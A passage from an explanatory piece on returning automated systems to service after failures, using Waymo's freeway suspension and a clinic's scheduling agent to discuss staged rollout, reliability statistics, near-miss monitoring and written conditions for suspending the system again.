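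The second problem came back after freeway rides resumed. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

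The same article reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that comparison is sound, human drivers covering the same miles would have had more than five times as many injury crashes.

The crash record is a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, since many passengers would switch to a more dangerous way of traveling. But it provides almost no evidence about how safely the cars behave around school buses, because none of the incidents Waymo linked to the fault caused a crash. Even one child struck at a bus stop would barely change an average over 270 million miles. A low average rate also doesn't help predict what a car will do at the next construction closure.

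Both facts are reasons to keep suspensions narrow, for example by stopping freeway rides while city rides continue. Austin's demand was probably too broad, since it would have stopped every ride for more than eight hours a day, but Waymo could have offered something narrower, such as avoiding streets with school bus stops during those hours.

### Returning in stages

The clinic can also bring its agent back gradually. Staff might first approve every change that involves a blank field, then only cancellations and refills, then a random sample.

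Littlewood and Wright's formula gives one way to decide how large each stage should be. After T sessions without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next t₀ sessions is t₀/(T + t₀). To keep this chance at 10%, the next stage can be a ninth as large as all the failure-free use so far. An agent with 9,000 failure-free test runs could do 1,000 real tasks and, if none failed, about 1,100 more.

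Returning a system to service in stages is slow, and the risks of the stages add up. Staging cannot prevent a failure in an agent that still has the fault, but it limits how many people the agent can affect before somebody notices. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more careful version called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which each stage depends on a conservative estimate of failure-free operation over a limited future period.

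Each stage has to last long enough for a recurrence to show up. Suppose the clinic's agent used to make one wrong cancellation in every 10,000 changes. At 200 changes a day, the clinic would need 150 days without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. If staff notice only half of the failures, it would need 300 days.

Near misses provide evidence faster. While cancellations still need staff approval, the developer can count how often staff reject one and investigate every rejection that involves missing information. The counting has to begin before the approvals end, because afterwards the only sign of a wrong cancellation may be a patient who turns up for the cancelled scan.

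### When to suspend again

The developer should write down the conditions for another suspension before the agent returns, when nobody yet has a reason to argue that the latest failure doesn't count. For the clinic they might be:

- If the agent cancels or refills anything wrongly and a patient could come to serious harm, staff turn off that function the same day, whatever the cause seems to be.
- If a related but minor failure appears, the agent goes back one stage.
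- If the logs stop or nobody is reviewing them, staff approve every change until that is fixed.
- If anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the people who answer its questions, the agent retakes the acceptance test.

A receptionist should be able to act on the first condition without calling the developer. Restarting should be harder. The developer first has to explain why the acceptance test missed the failure and add cases that would have caught it. The new test should also be longer than the previous one.
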